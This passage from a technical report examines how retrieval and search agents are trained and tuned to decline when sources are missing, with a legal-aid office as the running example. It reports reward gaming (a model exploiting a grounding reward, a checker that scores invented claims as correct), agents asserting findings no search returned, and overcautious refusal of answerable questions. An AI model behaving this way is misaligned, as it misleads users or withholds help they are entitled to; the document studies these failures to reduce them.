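With $\gamma = 0.2$, a model that gets a question right 30% of the time receives a reward of 0.21 for declining and an average of 0.30 for answering, so answering is the better choice. At a success rate of 5%, the reward is 0.45 for declining and an average of 0.05 for answering. Without the second term, the two rewards are equal at a success rate of about 25%, so this setting encourages answers that are more likely wrong than right. With $\gamma = 1$, the break-even point is 50%.

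For the agent that had first learned from a stronger model's transcripts, $\gamma = 0.2$ lowered correct answers from 55.2% to 52.9%, averaged over three sets of questions that need several linked facts. Its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The early training also made fixed rewards much safer. With a fixed reward of 0.6, the agent answered 43.8% of questions correctly and 14.1% wrongly, which is slightly better than any setting of AWA-RL at a penalty of 4. AWA-RL's advantage is therefore mainly at low penalties and in avoiding collapse.

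The right reward also depends on the model. On medical exam questions, Jha and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for abstaining. Granite 3.3 2B declined every question, while Qwen3 4B declined 41%. Granite's refusal was reasonable, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 65% confidence, and the model was right less than half the time. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

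### Rewards checked against retrieved documents

All these rewards need a correct answer to compare against, and long replies rarely have one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead compare the whole reply with documents. They collect up to ten web pages for each training request in advance. During training, a search picks the eight most relevant passages, and a second model checks the reply against them for contradictions. The reply earns 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. A separate term keeps the model being trained close to its original behavior so that it doesn't stop answering.

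Training with an all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, averaged over two sets of short questions. It lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a graded reward that gave partial credit for the share of correct claims.

This reward has a serious gap for private records, because if the assistant invents a ruling that no document mentions, the checker finds no contradiction and gives it full marks. The researchers also discarded every request with fewer than three web pages, so training left out the requests with the least evidence. An office would have to require that the passages support each claim, not just that they don't contradict it.

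Models can also game a reward for supporting their reasoning with sources. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded search models for reasoning that followed from the retrieved text. When the researchers added this reward at the start of training, the model learned to exploit it and answered fewer questions correctly. In the final version, they gave the reward a weight of only 0.05.

### Memory limits and passage limits

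The main objection to rewarding correct answers is that it teaches a model how often it gets a kind of question right, rather than whether the passages it was given contain the answer. On public questions the two often agree, because a model that remembers a fact can do well without checking the passages. Memory doesn't help with private records. If a caseworker asks about a deadline in the office handbook, the model can't recall it whether or not the search returned the right page, but it should answer if the page is there and decline if it isn't.

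The details of the rewards make this worse for search agents. AWA-RL sets the same basic refusal reward for a question whether or not a particular search found the source. *BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only if no attempt in the group was correct, so the model gets no reward for honestly reporting a failed search if another attempt found the answer.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) removed a decisive result from 160 records of an agent's work and asked a Qwen model about the outcome. The model abstained once, and 72 of its replies (45%) matched the hidden answer. An accuracy reward would have given those 72 replies full credit, though the records didn't support them. Zhao and colleagues also tested search agents trained on final answers. On HotpotQA, the agents correctly judged whether the passages were sufficient about 70%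 of the time, compared with 83.7% for the researchers' own model. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the agents normally search several times and had only one turn in this test.

Answer-based rewards teach a model something useful when passages are present. With retrieval, Wei and colleagues' training cut Llama's wrong answers on MuSiQue from 73.0% to 15.9%, while correct answers rose slightly from 12.5% to 15.0%. The published results don't separate questions by whether the passages contained enough to answer them, so it's unclear whether the model was checking the passages or had learned to avoid difficult questions.

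One reply to the objection is to reward the model separately for correctly judging whether the passages are enough to answer the question. GRACE gives 0.5 for the correct format and another 1 for a correct judgment. The model earns more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer only if the passages are sufficient and it says so. The researchers know the correct judgment in every example because they removed the needed passages themselves.

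| Model and test | Declined when evidence was missing, before → after | Correct when evidence was present, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, research papers | 42.2% → 74.9% | 78.8% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 60.8% → 66.2% | 89.5% → 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, research papers | 30.7% → 74.5% | 70.6% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 89.2% → 44.6% | 27.4% → 88.9% |

The last row shows that training can overcorrect. Llama refused far too often before training, and afterward it answered most of the questions whose evidence was missing.

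Without such labels, an office could have another model judge sufficiency, but the judge's errors would then affect the training. The trained judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 6.44%, but it called 31.6% of sufficient sets insufficient. Using its verdicts as a reward would teach a model to decline many questions it could answer. Gu and colleagues use a judge for the narrower task of recognizing whether the reply abstained. That judge reads only the last two paragraphs of the final answer, so it could miss an invented claim earlier in a long reply.

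Another approach is to train on documents the model can't remember. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team rewrote 3,515 public documents, changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and shuffling lists. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but scored close to zero after the team rewrote the standard. The team then had a strong model answer each new question with and without its document. They kept a question only if the answer met at least 60% of the marking criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed this test at first.

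Training on the result raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on a test of using long documents from 13.7% to 24.6%. Every training question came with its documents, so the experiment doesn't test abstention. An office could adapt the training data by adding a second copy of each question, with the needed passage removed and a refusal as the correct response. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made documents about invented events with matching questions, although its purpose was to study memorization.

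Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines training on invented documents with some passages removed, a separate reward for judging whether the sources are sufficient, and testing on an organization's real private files. Most of the abstention experiments in this section used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may need different rewards.

### Later training and new domains

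Ordinary training can undo a model's learned ability to decline. *SEAT* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a set of new facts and then asked it about unrelated things it had never learned. The original model usually abstained, but the fine-tuned one answered confidently. Its internal representations of questions it could answer and questions it couldn't had become indistinguishable. This also happened with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. An office that trains a model on a new year's housing law could therefore make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer.

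Kirichenko and colleagues saw Tülu 3 abstain less after training on checkable answers, but on questions with missing details, abstention had already fallen sharply when the model learned from written example responses. They suggest adding more questions with missing details at that earlier stage. By the same reasoning, the office should include missing-source examples in every later training run and repeat its paired test afterwards.

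How well declining transfers to new subjects depends heavily on the training method. Training Llama on general search queries with KARL cut its wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% and raised correct answers slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. TruthRL's reward cut wrong answers further, to 4.0%, but also reduced correct answers to 39.0%. R-Tuning transferred worst. Wei and colleagues found that their R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of school mathematics problems, most of which the original model could solve. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a much smaller change, from one set of medical exam questions to another, and found that the trade-off between caution and correct answers carried over.

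These transfer tests all use public questions with known answers, so a model could pass them by recognizing subjects where its memory is weak. The model's memory is strong on the subject of the caseworker's question, how courts treat repair notices, and only the particular orders are missing. Before relying on a trained model, the office should therefore test it on the 50 questions from its own log whose sources the office knows it lacks.

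## When a search agent should stop searching

Training can make a model more willing to decline, but a search agent must also decide when to decline. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and chooses each time whether to search again or reply. A search may turn up nothing useful because of a retrieval miss, which a better query can fix. If the cause is a corpus gap, another search costs money and gives the agent more passages to mistake for an answer.

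### What a failed search shows

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use Bayes' rule to work out how much each failure should lower the agent's hopes. Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the fact, and $a$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, either the fact was never there, which had probability $1-p$, or it is there and every search missed it, which had probability $p(1-a)^k$. The chance that the next search succeeds is therefore

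$$q(k) = \frac{p\,a\,(1-a)^k}{1-p+p(1-a)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the chances fall like this:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.04 |

A failed search is stronger evidence that a fact is missing when $a$, the chance that a search finds a fact that is there, is high. One failure would cut the chance that the fact is there from 60% to 13% if $a$ were 0.9, but only to 55% if $a$ were 0.2. The value of $a$ also depends on who writes the queries. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time, and the best agent did so about 70% of the time.

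In Wang, Liu and Wang's model, the agent can also ask a person. After asking, it should keep searching while it waits, as long as $q(k)$ times the cost a success would save exceeds the cost of a search. In their example, a search costs 0.1 and a success saves 3 (1 for the person's time and 2 for the expected wait). The agent should therefore keep searching while $q(k)$ is above about 0.033, so with the values in the table it stops after five failures. It should ask at once if interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if interrupting costs 8.

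The legal-aid office can estimate $p$ from its coverage audit and $a$ from how often its search returns a passage the office knows is there. For this year's unreported orders, $p$ might be 0.05, since somebody may have added a copy. The first search would then succeed with probability 0.025, so under these assumptions the agent should ask a person without searching, unless the interruption would be very disruptive.

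In the model, the agent always recognizes a failed search. Vector search makes this hard because it always returns something. Suppose each search for an absent source has a 5% chance of returning a passage that the agent takes for the answer. Over five searches, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Such mistakes may partly explain why iterative retrieval lowered correct abstention in DECLINECRAFT.

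### Repeated searches are not independent

The formula also assumes that each search has the same chance of finding the fact, whatever the earlier searches returned. But agents tend to search for nearly the same thing again. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,482 recorded runs of one agent. The first search returned ten new results, the second an average of 7.6, the third 6.6, and searches from the eighth onward 3.9. Consecutive queries had a similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and resubmitting an old one. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests searches for research papers, the first search returned about two-thirds of the target papers that an agent saw during a run. About half of the targets did not appear in any of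 the run's searches.

As an extreme case, suppose again that $p = 0.6$, but half of the facts in the records turn up on the first search and the other half never turn up, however the agent words the query. The first search still succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails, later searches have no chance of succeeding, but the probability that the fact is in the records falls to 43% and stays there. Under the independence assumption, it would fall to 9% after four failures.

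Real searches fall between these cases, so the formula overstates both the chance that another search will succeed and the certainty that the document is absent. An agent may have good reason to stop searching but not to say that the document doesn't exist.

The remedy is to change the queries substantially. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical change was nearly four times as large as GPT-4.1 Nano's. Simply searching more is not a good sign. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents, and the weakest, gpt-oss-120b, searched the most, averaging 31.8 rounds per question. This doesn't show that the extra searches caused the errors, because harder questions and weaker models both lead to more searching.

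### Over-searching

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* measures what extra searches cost. The researchers defined over-searching as continuing to search when the share of correct responses has stopped improving, counting an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. They measured the cost per correct response as

$$\frac{\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}}.$$

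Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% and doubled the cost per correct response. As o4-mini's search limit was raised from 0 to 19, its accuracy leveled off after about seven searches, but abstention kept falling and the cost kept rising. For most models, answering an unanswerable question was the most expensive outcome.

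Each unanswerable question asked about a future event, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details, so most are easier to recognize than the caseworker's question. Agents also fail to stop when a question's problem emerges only during the search. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) has 889 unanswerable questions that need several linked searches, and the best of ten frontier models stopped correctly on 42.9% of them.

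Models over-searched less when the search results indicated that the question had no answer. They abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when every relevant result indicated this, but on only 16% to 20% when every relevant result seemed to support an answer. Such warnings are rare because people mostly write down what they know. The researchers added ten artificial warnings per question to the corpus, but average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search seldom ranked them highly. An office has more control over its search tool and can make it report a gap directly.

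### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran tested this idea in *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026). They ran each question twice on a keyword index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the index intact and once with the answer filtered out. The filter removed every passage of the articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, plus any other passage containing the answer's wording.

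The researchers dropped most candidate questions: those with yes/no or numerical answers, those whose answer appeared in more than 2,000 passages, those the intact index couldn't answer, and those whose answer still appeared in the top 50 results after the removal. This left 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 783 from HotpotQA, of which they used 300. They scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents had received from indexes with passages removed and found no correct answers, so any correct answer the agents gave had to come from memory.

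When the source was missing, the tool returned one of five messages in place of its usual results. The agents weren't told beforehand that this could happen, and they could search up to eight times. The table shows how often they abstained, averaged over both sets of questions. In the last row, the agents used the ordinary tool, and their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) included an added one-sentence instruction to answer "unknown" if the results didn't support an answer.

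| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The usual five passages | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| The usual passages, after a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | Not tested on both |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% | 2.9% |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% | 3.2% |
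| The same, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 5.9% |
| The usual passages, with the added system prompt sentence | 32.3% | 17.3% |

For the first three agents, the explanation cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning barely helped, presumably because the agents still had passages to use. The advice mattered most for Haiku on Natural Questions, where it raised abstention from 34.2% to 69.6%.

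Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory. With the explanation, they were right on 39% of the questions with missing sources and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. The system prompt made them abstain more often than the explanation did, but right answers fell by about 10 points and wrong ones by only about 5, so the extra abstentions did more harm than good on public trivia. With private records, a model has no right answers to lose by abstaining, but the researchers didn't test any. They also didn't combine the refusal with the system prompt sentence on these two models.

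Search-R1, which was trained with rewards only for correct answers, abstained less than 1% of the time after the explanation. It searched more often before answering, and in 72% of its wrong answers its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one case, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

### How well a real tool can detect the gap

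The refusals in that table came from a perfect signal, because the researchers knew which sources they had removed. A real tool has to guess from its results whether sources are missing. The next table shows four automatic triggers on Natural Questions, with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Trigger for the refusal | Missing-source questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstention when the source was missing |
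|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Formula based on the search scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Reranking model, strict setting | 25.7% | 4.3% | 29.2% |
| Reranking model, looser setting | 46.3% | 8.2% | 45.1% |
| Language model that judges each passage | 61.1% | 28.4% | 53.7% |
| Perfect signal | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |

Abstention rises roughly in line with the share of missing-source questions that trigger a refusal. An office whose agent obeys refusals can therefore predict how much a better detector would help before building one. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the main weakness for such agents. For Sonnet and Opus, even a perfect detector would help little by itself.

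False refusals can lower accuracy. On HotpotQA, the judging model made the tool refuse at least once on 51.7% of the answerable questions given to Haiku, and Haiku's accuracy on those questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. The office could use one of the passage detectors described earlier as its trigger, but it should first measure false refusals on queries that its own agent writes.

### Agents that ignore their own judgment

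Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that agents can usually tell when search results are useless but keep searching anyway. A better detector may therefore be unnecessary. The researchers gave agents questions from HotpotQA, a budget of eight actions and a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right.

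The agents rated the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such ratings in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but mostly did not make them stop in response to useless results. When the prompt stated the action budget, the smaller models tended to wait until their last action to answer, and doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. The three small models did not stop based on the number of useless results even when a running count was shown at every step.

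The rule did work when it was enforced by the harness, the program that runs the agent and its tools. After five useless results in a row, the harness removed every option except answering. A useful result restarted the count. Haiku's success rate over all the conditions rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and four open models gained between 2.6 and 6.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent that had based its stopping partly on the evidence without this help, gained too little to distinguish from chance. When models state their judgments while reasoning, the harness can usually extract them from the reasoning without an extra model call.

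Success in this test meant a correct answer, so stopping helped because the agents could answer from memory. In an office with private records, the harness would leave the agent two options, declining or referring the question to a person. The limit of five suits tools that recover within three failures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it would need adjusting elsewhere. The harder versions of their test are closer to the caseworker's problem, because the useless results were on topic. Agents recognized these results as useless 76% to 97% of the time, so a rule based on their judgments would sometimes reset the count by mistake.

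### Queries that can come back empty

A search that can return nothing is another way to expose a gap. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) let the agent write logical queries with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. The index selects the passages that satisfy the query, then ranks only those. Rewording a vector query often brings back the same passages because the meaning barely changes, but adding or removing a required word changes which passages are eligible.

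The researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. The agent with logical queries declined to answer more often than an agent that used a mix of keyword and vector search (82.8% against 76.7%) and gave fewer unsupported wrong answers (8.3% against 12.8%). On a large Wikipedia collection with its sources intact, the two were equally accurate, at about 72%. The logical agent was clearly worse on one of three smaller collections, and a 4-billion-parameter model did about three points worse with logical queries than with the mixed search.

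Zeng and colleagues attribute the extra abstentions to failures the agent can see. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the refusal study, where an empty list alone more than tripled abstention in three agents.

An empty result means only that no passage contains the required words. If the caseworker's agent searches for "repair notice" AND "unreported", it will miss an order that uses "notice of disrepair" and doesn't contain the word "unreported". The agent should join likely alternatives with OR and avoid requiring words that describe a document but don't appear in it.

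### Checking every place before claiming absence

An agent needs different evidence to stop searching than to claim that something doesn't exist. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) distinguishes absence from the retrieved results from absence in a set of records known to be complete. If the office had the court's full register of this year's orders, and the register showed what each order was about, checking every entry could justify saying that the court made none about repair notices. Finding nothing in the handbook could not justify that claim. Even a complete set shows only which records it contains now, because someone may have deleted others.

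The reason a search returned nothing also matters, because a database that timed out can look the same as one that holds nothing. To separate such cases, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a system label each required item as found, searched for without a match, impossible to look up because of an error, or out of date. Unless every required item is found, the system must name the missing item and either abstain or refer the decision to a person.

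*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether an agent has searched enough to answer no. Each question in its "Silence" part asks whether something happened and comes with a list of places the agent must check before answering no. A program compares this list with a log of the agent's searches and the documents it opened. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%, so an agent that correctly guesses "no" without checking those places earns little.

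One question asked whether an employee named Jamie had been involved in creating a page in the company's internal wiki on a certain date. The page existed and was among the eleven documents on the list. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it and replied that there was no such page. It scored 0 for the answer, 0.273 for the search and 0.191 overall. Two other models, given only the question and the reply, rated the reply 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity that day. Neither judge had the log showing what the agent had opened, which a judge needs in order to grade a claim that something doesn't exist.

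Over 39 such questions, DeepSeek's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without them. The sample is too small to show that the tools lowered the score, but they clearly didn't make DeepSeek reliable when it claimed that something was absent. Flynt tested only this model, on the records of an invented company.

### A stopping procedure for the legal-aid office

The office can set a search limit for each kind of source. The values below are illustrative, and the office allows another search only if that search has at least a 5% chance of success.

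| Source the question needs | $p$ | $a$ | Chance that the next search succeeds, from the first search on | Searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office handbook | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81, 0.43, 0.07, 0.01 | 3 |
| Published decisions | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.21, 0.14, 0.08, 0.04 | 4 |
| This year's unreported orders | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0 |

Since repeated searches overlap, these limits are probably generous. The agent then works as follows:

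1. It identifies which documents the question needs and checks the office's source survey for each. If the survey lists a source as closed, the agent looks in the corpus's list of documents for a recently added copy and does not search further for that source.
2. For any other source, it searches first on the question alone, without the tenant's history. If that fails, it tries a logical query with alternative terms, and then follows references from the passages it has found. A query that returns mostly the same passages doesn't count as a new attempt to find the source, but it does use up one of the allowed searches.
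3. After each search, a detector checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they aren't, the tool withholds them and returns a short explanation with advice to try another query or decline. The system prompt repeats the instruction to decline, for models that ignore the tool's message.
4. When the agent reaches the limit, the harness removes the search tool. The agent can then only decline or refer the question to a person.
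5. The harness records each place checked, the query, and whether the result was a failed match or an error. After an error, it retries the search once and doesn't count the error as evidence of absence.

Step 3 needs an exception for questions with several parts, because a passage that answers one part is worth keeping even if the others remain unanswered. A system such as CERTIFY, which checks each required fact separately, can tell which parts have been answered. Researchers have tested most of these measures one at a time and on public questions, so the office should run the whole procedure on its paired test before relying on it.

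For the caseworker's question, the survey lists this year's unreported orders as closed, and the document list shows no recent additions. The agent therefore stops without running a vector search, which could return five persuasive passages about late notices. The log records that the agent checked the survey and the document list, and that nobody has searched the court's files.

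## Setting the threshold and wording the refusal

The stopping procedure uses a detector to score whether the passages are sufficient, and the office has to choose the score below which the assistant declines. If the score were a reliable probability of being right, the penalty for a wrong answer would determine the cut-off. Few scores are that reliable, so the office has to measure how many wrong answers the assistant still gives at each cut-off.

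### Putting a bound on the remaining errors

The office draws 500 questions at random from its log, leaving out any it used to build the detector or the prompt. The assistant answers all of them, and a caseworker marks each answer right or wrong. An answer to a question whose source is missing counts as wrong. The office can then count, for any cut-off, how many questions the assistant would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong.

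Suppose a cut-off of 0.7 leaves 300 answers, 6 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the office may have drawn a lucky sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate $q$ at which six or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{300}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{300-i} = 0.05$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.039$, so the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 4%. With no errors, the same equation gives roughly the $3/n$ limit used for elusion samples.

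That confidence holds for one cut-off chosen in advance. If the office tries ten and keeps the best, that cut-off may have done well only by chance. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) fixes the list of cut-offs before anyone looks at the labels and divides the permitted 5% chance of a bound being too low among them. With ten cut-offs, each gets 0.5%, and the bound for 6 errors in 300 rises to 5.1%.

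Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a less wasteful procedure. It starts at the strictest cut-off, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. With a target of 5% errors and Clopper–Pearson bounds, the office's results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
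| 0.8 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 370 | 12 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The office would choose 0.7. The observed rate at 0.6 is well below the target, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%. The result applies only to the system tested, so the office would need to recalibrate if it changed the model, prompt or search tool.

The choice of bound matters a lot with samples this small. Hoeffding's inequality, one of three bounds that Kotte compares, also works when answers get partial credit. For 6 errors in 300 answers, it gives an upper bound of 9.8% on the error rate.

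Before calibrating anything, the office should check whether its target is realistic. If the assistant would get a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong by answering everything, and the target is $\alpha$, then it has to decline at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the questions, however good the detector is. With $\mu = 25\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is 21%. A perfect detector would remove 21 wrong answers from every 100, leaving 4 wrong among 79. Real detectors also remove right answers, so they have to decline more. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict target, and the best bound certified a threshold for only 80 of them.

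*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports results for a retrieval system tested on deliberately misleading passages. Declining the least certain 20% of questions raised accuracy on the rest from 52.6% to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%. That still leaves 22% of answers wrong, far above an office's 5% target.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker promise. It limits the expected loss, averaged over all the calibration samples the office might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular sample may do worse. In its basic form, the loss must never fall as the system answers more questions. The share of *all* questions that get a wrong answer meets this condition. The office picks the most permissive threshold for which

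$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 500 calibration questions and a target of 3%, the threshold can allow up to 14 wrong answers. But if the assistant answers only half of the questions, wrong answers to 3% of all questions make up 6% of the answers users see.

Users care about the error rate among the answers a model gives. Loosening the threshold can lower this rate as well as raise it, because each extra right answer brings it down. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this caused a mistake in a published method. The method takes the loosest threshold at which the number of calibration errors plus one stays within the target share of answers, and they construct a case in which its error rate exceeds the target.

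Their repair starts from a threshold certified as safe on separate data and loosens it only slightly. Suppose that at the starting threshold the model answers half of the questions with a 2% error rate, the target is 5%, and the office has 999 calibration questions. Under one version of their rule, the threshold can then move past at most 14 more of those questions. The stepwise test in the table doesn't need this repair, because it doesn't assume that errors rise steadily.

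A retrieval system may need two thresholds set together. In *BalanceRAG*, Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a model answer from memory if its uncertainty is low, search if it isn't, and decline if it is still too uncertain after the search. They test pairs of thresholds with the same binomial calculation. When a pair passes, they transfer its share of the permitted error probability to slightly looser pairs, which are likely to be safe too. They allowed a 10% chance of failure, and the test error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of 100 random splits of a trivia dataset.

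This order of steps is wrong for private records, because the assistant would skip the search if it had a confident guess from memory. The office could use the same method to set a different pair of thresholds, such as the scores below which the assistant searches again and below which it declines.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose a detector catches 60% of missing-source questions and wrongly refuses 10% of answerable ones. If a share $g$ of questions lacks a source, the share of its refusals that are right is

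$$\frac{0.6\,g}{0.6\,g + 0.1\,(1-g)}.$$

The detector is the same in every row below.

| Questions lacking a source | Refusals per 100 questions | Refusals that are right | Answers with no source behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 10.9 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 15% | 17.5 | 51% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 25.0 | 72% | 16% |
| 50% | 35.0 | 86% | 31% |

The first row matches the share of canaries in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, and the last matches the office's paired test. When 5% of questions lack a source, three out of four refusals are mistaken, and caseworkers will probably learn to ignore them. At 30%, the refusals are fairly trustworthy, but about one answer in six has no source to support it.

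The paired test is therefore good for measuring the 60% and the 10%, but the office has to get $g$ from its log. Thresholds chosen on the paired test would be too strict for ordinary use, and those chosen in a month when nobody asked about unreported orders would be too lax.

All the guarantees above assume that future questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. If the share of missing sources rose from 5% to 30%, unsupported answers would rise from 2.3% to 16% even if the system stayed the same. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's underlying error rate was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14. Adjusting the threshold after each marked answer did not fix this at any setting tried, although it helped when conditions changed gradually.

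The calculations also assume that questions are independent, but users repeat questions. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) studied the support assistant at a supercomputing center run by Argonne National Laboratory. Its 1,229 sessions began with only 927 distinct questions, one of which appeared 33 times. With such repetition, 300 marked answers can provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. The office should keep one copy of each question, though the bound will then describe distinct questions rather than total traffic.

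### What a refusal should contain

A model can be right to decline and still give a useless reply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that legal AI should be judged by whether valid, applicable authority supports each claim that could affect what a user does. They wrote three replies to each of six legal questions: a default rule with a real citation, a broad refusal, and an answer narrowed to what the law supports.

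A tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. The broad refusal, "I cannot give legal advice about housing law," avoids inventing a deadline but doesn't help the tenant. The narrowed reply helps without inventing one, by explaining that the deadline depends on the location, the lease, the notice date and the court or tribunal. It offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice.

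A user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A model that refuses broadly would recommend a lawyer, but it would be more useful to tell the user that the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

All six broad refusals were true but failed Taranukhin and Shwartz's test of whether the reply suited the situation. They would have an assistant decline the specific unsupported conclusion and still answer, ask or warn where it can. Because they wrote the replies themselves, the exercise shows that a grader can tell the two kinds of reply apart, but not how often real assistants give useless refusals.

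For a missing source, a useful refusal has four parts. The system should fill in most of them from its records instead of leaving them to the model:

| Part | Where it comes from | The caseworker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the system checked | The search log | "I checked our source list and the index of documents." |
| Which fact is missing | The survey or the sufficiency check | "This year's unreported orders aren't there, so I could not verify how the court treated late notices." |
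| Where it might be | The survey | "The local court holds the orders and may supply copies." |
| What the system can still answer | Passages it has found, or an offer to search | "I can look up how published appeal decisions treat late notices." |

The last part is only an offer because the agent stopped before searching the published decisions. The phrase "could not verify" avoids denying the premise. It comes from earlier research that Thakur and colleagues cite to support their labels.

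A model that writes its own explanation for refusing may make one up, and inventing a court office is as much a confabulation as inventing a court order. *PassiveQA* (2026) reduces this risk by having a program choose the reason before the model writes anything. The program distinguishes between a topic that is entirely absent and one that is present but lacks the needed detail.

*RefusalBench* (2025) has a similar list of reason codes. One covers information at the wrong level, as when someone asks for the average salary of fifty employees and the documents give only two salaries. Its false-premise code applies even when the search results merely fail to support what the user assumed, which would encourage premise denial when a document is missing. The office should use this code only when a source contradicts the user.

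### Documents the user may not see

The assistant can name the unreported orders because their existence is not secret. Restricted files are harder to handle because a permission filter hides them from the model as well as the user, so the model can write an answer that is faithful to every passage it is given and still wrong.

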